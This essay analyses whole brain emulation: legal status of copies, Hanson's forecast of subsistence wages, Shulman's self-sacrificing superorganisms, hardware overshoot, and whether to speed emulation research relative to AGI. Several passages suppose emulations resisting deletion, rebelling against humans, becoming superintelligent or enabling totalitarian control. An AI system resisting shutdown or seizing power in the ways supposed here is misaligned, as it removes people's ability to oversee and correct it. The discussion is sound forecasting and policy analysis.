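Marriage depends on another person's consent. Ruth's husband agreed to marry one woman, so starting nine emulations of her should not give him nine more wives. Each emulation could propose to him, but he should be free to refuse, and existing limits on the number of spouses would apply unless lawmakers changed them.

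Voting rights are harder to assign. If every new emulation gets a vote, a rich candidate can gain votes by paying to copy supporters. But if all of Ruth's successors share one vote forever, people who have lived separate lives for decades are denied an equal say. A waiting period would discourage copying just before an election and still give long-lived emulations a vote, although someone with enough money and patience could make the copies early.

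If Ruth's emulation commits a crime after the copies separate, a court should punish only that emulation. If Ruth committed the crime before the scan, all her successors may remember doing it. A victim can recover compensation once from the group, but if ten successors each serve a ten-year sentence, they serve a hundred years in total. Whether they all deserve punishment depends on whether they are all Ruth. A court can still restrict any successor that remains dangerous, because the danger depends on what that successor is likely to do next. It could also restrict a dangerous emulation restored from a backup made before the crime, since that emulation might have the same reasons to commit the crime even though it would not remember it.

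## Forecasting a society with emulations

How to divide property and votes among copies becomes an urgent question only if people make very many copies. The economist Robin Hanson predicts that they will. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a world that emulations might create in the next century or so, including details such as how hot its cities would be and how old its workers would usually be.

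Hanson assumes that emulations work and are cheap, and that no other kind of AI can yet replace human workers. He sets aside whether emulations are conscious and whether they are the same people as the originals. He applies standard economics and other social science because he expects a good copy of a human mind to respond to prices, rivals and friends much as humans do. In the terms used for Ruth, he assumes F but not C or I.

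F does not imply that emulations will be cheap to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that renting processors for one human emulation would cost about $350 million a year. To compete with a worker who earns $35,000, that price would have to fall 10,000-fold, which would take about 27 years if it halved every two years. Until then, an emulation could be a great scientific achievement but have almost no effect on wages.

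### From copying to low wages

Good surgeons earn a lot partly because training another one takes many years. An emulated surgeon is a computer file that can be copied. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by starting another, and each extra copy lowers the wage a little. This stops when the wage is close to the cost of running a copy.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke the wage for each type of job into parts. As a formula,

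w = h + T/n + x,

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and x is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Suppose hardware costs $1,000 a year, and training costs $1 million for each year that it stays useful. Ten copies would each have to earn at least $101,000, but 100,000 copies could accept about $1,010.

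Humans could not live on that. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, repeats Bostrom's point that humans would still do quite well if they owned some capital, kept most of it and did not multiply too fast. People without capital would need support.

An emulation on subsistence wages need not be hungry or ill, because its living expenses are for computing. Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?*, a summary of a talk by Hanson, describes beautiful bodies and a world without pain, hunger or disease, but also long working hours. Hanson reminds worried readers that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised Hanson's book on Econlib (2016), thinks such attempts to calm readers consistently backfire.

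Speed affects the cost too. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. Let c be the price of computing one hour of its thought, m the price of holding its memory for an hour on the clock, and s its speed relative to a human. An hour of thought then costs

c + m/s.

If memory is a large part of the cost, fast emulations are cheaper per hour of thought than slow ones. That fits Hanson's prediction that most emulations will run much faster than humans.

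### A thousand originals

The best surgeon can do only one operation at a time, so hospitals need thousands of others. Emulated copies of her could do every operation, and hospitals would hire the second-best surgeon only if she was cheaper or better at something. Hanson therefore expects employers to copy a few very productive people, usually in whole teams. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he imagines about 1,000 originals, each with a clan of possibly billions or even trillions of copies. Most workers would have a subjective age of 50 or more, when he expects productivity to peak. Most would also be temporary copies, deleted after one short task.

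### Doubling every month

Copying would speed up growth as well as lowering wages. In a common textbook model,

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7,

output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 23%, because there are too few people to use them. Doubling both doubles output. Hanson's article in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) points out that the emulated population could grow as fast as factories could make computers, so a shortage of labour would no longer hold the economy back.

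The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In Hanson's baseline forecast, an economy of emulations doubles every month or faster. At one doubling a month, it would be about 17 million times larger after two years.

This is the least secure number in the forecast, because other kinds of capital would have to grow as fast. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues similarly that artificial general intelligence would soon let the number of AI workers grow faster than physical capital such as railways, which are very hard to double quickly. It also notes that the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years. Monthly doubling would be more than 20 times faster, and factories, mines and power stations would all have to match it. If they could not, each extra worker would have less to work with, so wages would fall sooner but the economy would grow more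 slowly. The wage prediction is therefore easier to defend than the growth rate.

### What people have to believe

Hanson's forecast doesn't depend on anyone being right about consciousness or identity, but it does depend on what some people believe about them. For example, seven of ten equally skilled workers might refuse a destructive scan because they think it would kill them. The other three might expect to survive as their copies, and each allow a million. The economy would then have three million workers who all start out believing that people survive being copied. Even if the seven were right and the three originals had died, the economy would be the same.

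If polled, almost all of these emulations would agree that uploading preserves the person, compared with 27.5% of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey. Their answers would be no evidence about I, because selection would produce the same answers whether or not anyone had survived uploading.

Beliefs about deletion matter in a similar way. A copy who regards deletion after an hour's work as mild amnesia will accept ordinary pay, but one who regards it as death will demand much more, which raises x, or will refuse the job. Employers would prefer to copy people who regard deletion as amnesia, unless the law let them ignore a refusal.

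How the law treats emulations depends on what the public believes about them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. Participants expected a substantial part of the public to believe that digital minds exist within ten years of the first one, but they expected society to divide over the question and support for full civil rights to remain limited. They were asked to assume for these answers that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system. People might sympathize sooner with an emulation that had a familiar face and a grieving family.

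| Prediction | What it needs, besides F and cheap hardware | Does it depend on the truth about C or I? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | Nobody effectively limits copying | No |
| A few originals supply most workers | Some very productive people agree to copying | No |
| Most copies are short-lived | Copies accept deletion or cannot refuse it | No |
| Emulations gain legal rights | Enough people with power believe they are conscious | Only if the truth affects those beliefs |
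| The outcome is good | Somebody has a life worth living | Yes |

### A rich society with nobody in it

Two people can agree on the first four rows of the table and still disagree completely about whether to hope for such a future. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, "a Disneyland without children". Hanson's forecast describes such a society if C is false and emulations replace humans.

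Suppose, using invented values, that a human life is worth 1 and a hard-working emulated life is worth 0.1. Replacing ten billion humans with a trillion conscious emulations would raise the total value from 10 billion to 100 billion. If the emulations were unconscious, the total would fall to zero. But if long hours made each conscious emulation's life slightly bad, at −0.1, the total would be −100 billion, and a society of unconscious emulations would be much better. These sums count every copy fully, but under Kent's intuitions about replicated lives, good lives that are nearly identical would not all count fully.

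Emulations might also start out conscious and later stop being conscious. Bostrom warned in 2004 that unrestrained competition among them could remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. If engineers found that an emulated worker did her job faster without some process that produced feeling, they would have a competitive incentive to remove it. Economic statistics would record only the higher output, and she might still say she was fine.

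### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that short-lived copies could lead to superorganisms, which would be more powerful than a cheap workforce. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save a worker's state when she was rested and at her best, start a copy from it for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the ones who learned most, and delete the rest. It could test the loyalty of one saved state exhaustively and then trust fresh copies of it, because none would run long enough for its values to drift. Emulations who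 wanted to stay alive would resist these practices.

When wages are near subsistence, even a small advantage lets one group outbid others for hardware, so Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market. A country that banned them could fall behind one that allowed them. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by attacking first but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism might treat it as ordinary deletion and replace its lost members using hardware built from the spoils.

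The argument depends on what the copies value and believe, not on whether they really survive. Some might share Parfit's view of survival. Others might be like a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, as long as another copy takes up her projects.

The same loyalty could help prevent wars. Two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. If the inspectors were regularly reset to saved states, they could not carry home secrets that would help in an attack. Shulman thinks superorganisms would therefore make a single world authority easier to form. Such an authority might stop the development of weapons of mass destruction and limit reckless experiments on emulations, or it might impose a permanent totalitarian government, with a loyal copy watching each resident.

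Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman supposes. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. In nature and in business, loyalty is usually stronger within small groups than across large ones. Hanson also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. A copy could agree before it exists to start with certain resources and to end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to agree, but sees no reason for this to produce groups the size of a civilisation.

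Hanson's reply is persuasive for work that requires specialised knowledge, but weaker for police and soldiers. A guard who starts each morning from the same saved state may lose little by forgetting the previous day, and a dictator needs only one saved state that is reliably loyal.

### Theft, conflict and openness

Contracts are a good substitute for shared values only if somebody can enforce them. In a world of emulations, enforcement largely means protecting computers, because a thief can take over a data centre to run more workers, or copy an emulation's file to get a trained worker without paying for the training.

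In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce property rights in processor time. If processor time were easy to steal, emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between states. Hanson's alternative to superorganisms would also work less well, because groups with loyal members would have an advantage over groups that relied on contracts.

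Computer security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They find some support for the first possibility and tentatively recommend open science and free software. A laboratory could reasonably publish its general methods but keep individual scans private, because anyone who stole and ran a scan might be holding a person captive.

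Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that the order of research matters. Emulation appears safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. It may also be safer if technicians scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people's scans could then be available when emulation first works. A larger initial population would make it harder for one person's copies to dominate. They consider this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

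### How overshoot makes the change sudden

The argument for slower processors is that they would limit hardware overshoot, or surplus computing power. Suppose the world's suitable processors are worth $1 trillion. If one emulation needs $1 million of processors, at most a million emulations can run, far less than 1% of the human workforce. If prices halve every two years, $1 trillion of processors would run a billion emulations after about 20 years. Legislatures would have those two decades to revise laws on wages, votes and inheritance.

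Now suppose hardware follows the same path, but neuroscientists need those 20 years to make the first emulation work. A billion emulations could then start as soon as processor owners switched their hardware to running them. The technology would be the same in both cases, but in the second, nobody would have seen a small emulation economy before living beside a large one.

Several experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected a similar surplus for digital minds in general. They compared it with ChatGPT, where a new model reaches hundreds of millions of people as soon as OpenAI releases it. The comparison is more useful for forecasting how fast emulations could be copied than how fast they would start jobs, because someone must still train them and employers must find work for them.

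If owners used the surplus for speed instead, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would have more than 80 years to think during a month-long parliamentary debate. Sandberg (2018) warns that people can lose control of processes that become too fast to follow, and that inequality between fast and slow agents can grow. He adds that fast decisions may be worse if they rest on little data.

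### Whom to emulate first

With a large overshoot, the first successful scan could be copied into a billion workers before anyone had finished a second scan, so the character of the person scanned would matter enormously. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that the first emulation will inevitably become superintelligent. They compare choosing whom to scan to deciding what sort of god people would like to have.

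Feygin and colleagues would accept only volunteers, aged 21 to 65, from all over the world. Candidates should be content, charitable and averse to conflict. They should care more about other people's welfare than about power or tradition, and be good at finding new problems as well as solving known ones. The proposal would exclude people with significant brain injuries, a range of psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. It would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

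To select candidates, the project would advertise widely and use an application that explains the risks. Applicants would then take a long and deliberately tedious set of tests, and those who remained would live with one another and the researchers for as long as was practical. This would let observers see how candidates behaved from day to day and give candidates time to withdraw. If possible, the project would emulate several AI safety researchers at once, so that they could restrain any emulation that behaved badly.

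The long period of observation is the best part of this plan, because people can give flattering answers on a questionnaire. But no trial can show how someone will behave after being copied a million times. Tedious tests also favour patient, obedient people, who may not resist a bad order. Psychiatric diagnoses predict conduct only crudely, and excluding everyone who has one would remove many kind and careful people.

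Even if a team chooses a good person to scan, the emulation might not keep that person's values. *Superintelligence 27*, another post for the reading group, notes that inheriting human values might require higher fidelity than doing useful work. The team could scan a generous woman and produce an excellent worker without her generosity.

Even if the first person emulated is a good choice, competition may replace that emulation's clan with another if anyone can scan a more productive person the following year. Shulman hopes that people will select, test and cultivate benevolent early emulations, who could then form superorganisms and a world authority while their values were still close to human ones. On his account, good first subjects have a lasting effect only if they gain enough control to limit the competition, but that control would also make a bad first choice very hard to reverse.

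### Objections to Hanson's forecast

Governments could keep wages from falling by taxing copies, limiting their number or setting a minimum wage. Hanson agrees that minimum wage laws could keep pay up, but thinks they would put the places that adopted them at a disadvantage. At his growth rate, with the economy doubling every month, a country without such laws that started with 1% of the world's output would overtake all the others combined within seven months.

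This reply depends on how fast the economy would grow, which is the least certain number in the forecast. If factories and power stations limited growth to a doubling every few years, other countries would have time to copy the policy, negotiate or refuse to sell equipment. They might also act before the race began. The reply is still a good reason to think one country's law would not be enough.

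Emulations might also rebel. They would vastly outnumber humans, think faster and do most of the work, including guarding one another. Hanson expects some selection for emulations who peacefully accept the terms they agreed to before copying. He thinks this would take much less selection than the devotion Shulman describes, and points out that farmers long faced starvation if their land did not feed them. But an emulation may find the terms less fair when its money runs out than its original did when she signed.

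Changed values are a deeper problem for Hanson's method, because he predicts how emulations will behave from how humans behave. The further engineers alter emulations, the less his evidence applies. Shulman notes that competition could force groups to adopt alterations that raise productivity but risk insanity or a change of values.

Caplan finds a similar problem even without alterations. In an earlier Econlib post on the book (2016), he points out that Hanson reasons from typical humans while predicting that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. If they did, he says, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of what happened.

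Hanson's reply to Shulman also partly answers Caplan. Hanson argued that making minds more devoted to a team would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, so employers who need inventive engineers may have to tolerate difficult ones. Caplan's objection is still strong against predictions about friendship, love or leisure, but it hardly affects the prediction about wages, because uncomplaining workers would accept even lower pay.

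The remaining objection is that other AI may arrive before emulations. In 2016 Hanson replied that AI researchers he had asked informally thought their fields had come only 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years, which suggested that two to four centuries of work remained. AI has since advanced far faster. His wage argument would still apply to any worker that people can copy cheaply, but most of his social predictions depend on the workers resembling humans, which other AI might not.

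### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad's survey from February and March 2025 shows how far expectations had moved from Hanson's scenario. For each type of system, participants judged how likely it is that some could in principle have subjective experiences. They also predicted which type would be the first digital mind.

| Type of system | Could be conscious in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
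|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning system | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

The 88% figure concerns whether *some* brain simulation could be conscious, so it is not a credence in C given F. A supporter of integrated information theory could agree that some simulation could be conscious while denying that Ruth's emulation is conscious when it runs on rented graphics processors. The figure still shows that these experts considered brain simulations the strongest candidates for consciousness in principle.

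The 15% is the probability that a brain simulation will be the first digital mind, so the probability that a conscious emulation will ever exist could be higher. The 15% also accounts for the chance that nobody ever creates a digital mind. If someone does, the mean answers, rather than the medians, imply about a 23% chance that a brain simulation comes first. The survey counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so an emulated mouse that felt pain might not qualify.

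Participants gave practical reasons for the low figure. Investors were putting far more money into machine learning, and large projects to simulate the brain had missed their goals. Some thought AI might later speed up emulation.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. This could have raised the 88%, but it has no obvious effect on how participants ranked emulation against machine learning. The median participant gave only a 27.5% chance that any digital mind would come before artificial general intelligence, and some cited long timelines for emulation as a reason. If this forecast is right, the first emulations will enter a labor market where competition from AI already determines wages.

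## Whether to speed up or hold back emulation research

Emulation research gets so little money that one rich donor could change its pace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates the field's funding at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. More money could also change the order in which emulations and other advanced AI arrive. Differential technology development means trying to develop safer technologies before more dangerous ones, and researchers have long disagreed about whether emulation is one of the safer ones.

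### The case for speed

An emulation of a decent person would start with that person's motives, but nobody has shown how to guarantee that an AI designed from scratch will care about people. Salamon writes in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer.

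*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Salamon on joint work with Shulman, described how this might work. Suppose one developer is four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulated researchers think a thousand times faster than people, they have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. The developer could also test saved copies of the researchers exhaustively, as Shulman's superorganisms would. Faster computers would speed up the researchers as well as the AI programs they were studying, which would make those programs easier to follow.

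The figure of four thousand years depends on hardware that may not exist. The 2026 memo estimates that early emulations could run at most about five times faster than a person, because thousands of processors have to exchange results for every tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. A four-year lead would then give each emulated researcher twenty years of working time. That would still be useful, but the developer could get the same amount of work by hiring five people in place of each emulation.

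The medical argument, that doctors could test treatments on emulations first, doesn't depend on speed or on human motives. Schons, writing in Asimov Press, gives mental health research as an example. Some of these benefits could come from models of single circuits, decades before anyone emulates a whole human brain.

Dying people have the most personal reason to want speed. Suppose a million of them a year would choose a scan once it was available, and each had Ruth's illustrative 0.32 chance of surviving as a working emulation. Bringing the date forward by one year would then save an expected 320,000 people, though it would save nobody if emulations are unconscious. The gain is also much smaller if brain preservation works, because a well-preserved brain can be scanned later. Making preservation cheap and reliable might therefore save more people than speeding up emulation.

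### The case against

Researchers must solve every part of the problem to emulate a whole brain, but an AI developer might need only one part, such as the rules by which synapses change when the brain learns. Neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain, could therefore arrive before emulation, and it need not have human motives. Salamon acknowledged that emulation's three main inputs (computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) would also speed up brain-like AI.

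*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* bases its argument on this danger but allows an exception. If another group had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but not finished building an AI with them, an emulation project could add little to the danger, and racing to finish the emulation might be worth it. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg were less worried about research in general and concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, since a team can copy a brain without understanding its algorithms.

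The 2026 memo tries to measure the effect. Its list of major advances in deep learning includes only two with a strong debt to neuroscience, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, and the later of these dates from 1989. The memo's central guess is that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Spending that sum on emulation would then bring AI forward by

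0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

This is a good answer to the claim that any spending on emulation speeds up AI appreciably, but a weaker one to the fear of a single large breakthrough. An average of 0.8 days could also result from a chance of about 1 in 2,300 of bringing AI forward by five years. A project that studied how brains learn would carry more of this risk than one that built better microscopes.

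Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser reported on a workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI designed from scratch came first. Their collective best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, mainly because doing so would bring machine superintelligence sooner. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had gathered these opinions. The workshop's conclusion is compatible with the 2009 poll, since a world that gets emulations first might be safer even if pushing for them makes the world less safe. The concern about bringing superintelligence sooner also counts against accelerating other AI research, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) accepted in their recommendations for a more controlled "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly far surpasses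 people.

Emulations would not remove the risk from AI, because emulated researchers could go on to build it. Society would then face two dangerous transitions. Bostrom discusses this problem in the chapter of *Superintelligence* that *Superintelligence 27* covers. Let r₁ be the risk of catastrophe when emulations arrive and r₂ the later risk from AI, if society survives the first transition. The total risk is

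1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI comes first and r₁ is 5%. Emulation first is safer only if r₂ is below about 16%, so emulations would have to make AI noticeably less dangerous. Suppose also that a push for emulation has an even chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30% risk. The push would then reduce the average risk only if r₂ were below about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate chance of producing neuromorphic AI can outweigh a real safety advantage of emulation.

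The remaining objection is that cheap copying could create suffering on an enormous scale, the concern behind Metzinger's proposed ban. A delay would give lawmakers time to prepare, but it would also increase the hardware overshoot, so more emulations could be suffering from the start.

### Which is likely to arrive first

By 2023, shorter forecasts for AGI had led some researchers to consider a crash programme to develop emulation. Foresight Institute held a workshop that year on whether emulation could arrive soon enough to make unaligned AI less dangerous. Its report named three conditions for this: AGI must not come extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that effort must not create other serious dangers. The report noted no consensus on whether the neuroscience needed for emulation would boost AI.

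Some participants were very optimistic. Robert McIntyre of Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought a team could scan one in a year for less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped even a mouse's brain. The 2026 memo estimates that the microscope parts alone would cost $1–2 billion.

AI has made brain mapping much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the tracings of its neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Google's newer tracing software removes most of that checking. The research organisation E11 Bio is also trying to reduce it, by giving each neuron a mix of proteins that shows up as a distinctive colour, so that neighbouring neurons are easier to tell apart.

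These advances help less with the slow work on tissue, and Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is still the late 2040s. Halving the remaining time would bring it to about 2037, while the memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Saad (2025) contrasts deep learning's impressive progress with modest progress on detailed human emulations, which may be decades away. AGI will probably come first, and better AI tools are unlikely to change that, because the same progress also brings AGI closer.

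Schons first took up emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. He thought that if researchers could transfer human thought and behaviour directly into AI models, the models might act more in line with human values. He is now "less certain" of this because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on science and medicine. His change of view is reasonable even if emulations would be perfectly trustworthy, because they cannot guide the transition to advanced AI if that transition ends before they exist.

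### What the 2026 memo concludes

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that, except in one unlikely situation, emulations could not arrive in time to reduce the risks of AGI and would not help if they did. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices and helped produce the cost estimates. The author claims the ideas and says that humans extensively edited the main text.

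According to the memo, one emulation needs roughly 20,000 processors, which could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Renting them would cost about 200 times as much per hour as hiring a senior human expert. Even if developers set aside 1% of the AI processors that the memo projects for the end of 2027, they could run only about 50 emulations, a small team of advisers that would cost far more than hiring the original people.

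An emulation might also be less trustworthy than the person scanned. If its synapses had fixed strengths, as in most current models, it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. If engineers added slightly wrong rules for how synapses change, its emotions and personality might gradually alter, like those of someone on long-term medication. A conversation on the first day could miss this. The memo adds that researchers can see more inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have tested such models far more. This is a strong point if those methods of inspection work. Someone who expects them to fail has more reason to value human motives, despite the flaws.

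The exception is a world that has agreed to stop developing more advanced AI and uses the pause to build emulations. Extra research now would matter only if it made emulations ready just before the agreement would otherwise have collapsed. Suppose the agreement has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the research saves Δ months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

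hΔ × e^(−hT).

It is low for a very stable agreement, which would last long enough anyway, and for a very unstable one, which would collapse too soon. It is highest when h is 1/T. The memo's author thinks $100 million would save about 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most 0.9%, and uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. The author also assumes a 1% chance that the world makes such an agreement and emulations are useful, and a fall of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time:

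0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003.

So $100 million would reduce the risk by 0.0003 percentage points. The 1% is the easiest figure to dispute, and using 10% instead would multiply the result by ten. By the same method, the first $10 million does five times as much good per dollar. The calculation is therefore a better argument against a billion-dollar crash programme than against modest funding. It leaves out medicine, the people emulation might save, and any suffering emulation might cause.

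### What each line of research could reveal

Some projects are worth funding mainly for the information they would produce. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after seeing a result, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. It is zero if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

Schons estimates about $100 million for a good model of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly, and about $1 billion for a first mouse. Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.3 that the mouse project would succeed, and values success at $3 billion. Funding it immediately has an expected value of

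0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1,

a loss of $100 million, so the funder should refuse. Now suppose the fly project has an 80% chance of success if a mouse emulation is feasible and a 30% chance if it isn't. The fly project then succeeds with a probability of 0.45, and its success raises the credence in the mouse project to 0.53. At that credence, the mouse project has an expected gain of $600 million. The information is worth 0.45 × $600 million, or $270 million, which is more than the fly project costs. It would be worth much less if flies turned out to be a poor guide to mice.

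| Research | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating a worm or fly | Whether wiring and recordings are enough to reproduce behaviour, and in how much detail | Whether the method works for mammals; C; I |
| Decoding a memory from a preserved brain | Whether the brain's structure stores memories in a form that people can read | Whether a full model would behave correctly; C; I |
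| Measuring how synapses change | Whether an emulation could go on learning as the original would | C; I |
| Emulating a trained mouse | Whether an emulation can keep what one individual learned | C; I |

A prize already exists for the second row. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group that Hayworth runs, offers $100,000 to anyone who can read a non-trivial memory from a static map of an animal's synapses, according to the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired. The podcast's panel of specialists discussed how to design such a test, what counts as a memory, what makes one non-trivial, and how slowly people correct the maps.

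In a convincing version of the experiment, researchers could train each of ten animals on one of four tasks, then ask analysts to identify each animal's task from its brain map alone. Analysts who guessed would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. Success would be strong evidence for the structural theory of memory, and should raise the estimates of the many neuroscientists who put the chance of decoding memories from a preserved brain at around 10%. Failure would be weaker evidence against the theory, because the map might contain the memory in a code that nobody can yet read.

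A success would also make preservation more attractive to someone who already expects to survive as an emulation. It shouldn't change an animalist's mind about identity, and no result in the table could show whether an emulated fly feels anything.

The research that emulation most needs may also be the most useful to AI developers. According to the memo, the critical uncertainty is the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. If brain research contains a dangerous shortcut to better AI, those rules are a likely source. Brain maps, microscopes and preservation methods seem safer to fund first, though they could also help someone discover the rules.

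### Keeping options open

Option value is the extra value of a choice that leaves other choices available. Suppose that running human emulations has an even chance of being worth 100 or −150. Starting now has an expected value of −25. If waiting ten years costs 10 but reveals which is true, people can start only in the good case, and waiting has an expected value of

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

If we learn nothing in the ten years, waiting only results in a loss of 10. Delay can therefore be very useful while engineers learn whether emulations are faithful and secure, but it may do little to settle whether they are conscious. Ten years could still give lawmakers time to appoint guardians and set up inspections, which would help no matter which theory of consciousness is true.

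Some steps cannot be undone, such as destructively scanning a brain or running an emulation that suffers. A government that allowed emulations as an experiment could not simply end the experiment once a million were running, because switching them off might be a mass killing.

Publication also cannot be undone, while a withheld finding can still be published later. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open methods and software, while *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* discusses closed projects that withhold dangerous findings. A laboratory could address both concerns by publishing its scanning methods and having outsiders review any discovery about learning before release.

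Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die every day and most of their brains decay. Preserving their brains keeps emulation possible for them without creating anything that might suffer. A preserved brain is safer in this respect than a finished scan, because a thief would have to scan it before running an emulation. Someone unsure whether emulation should ever go ahead can therefore support preserving brains now and still oppose running human emulations.
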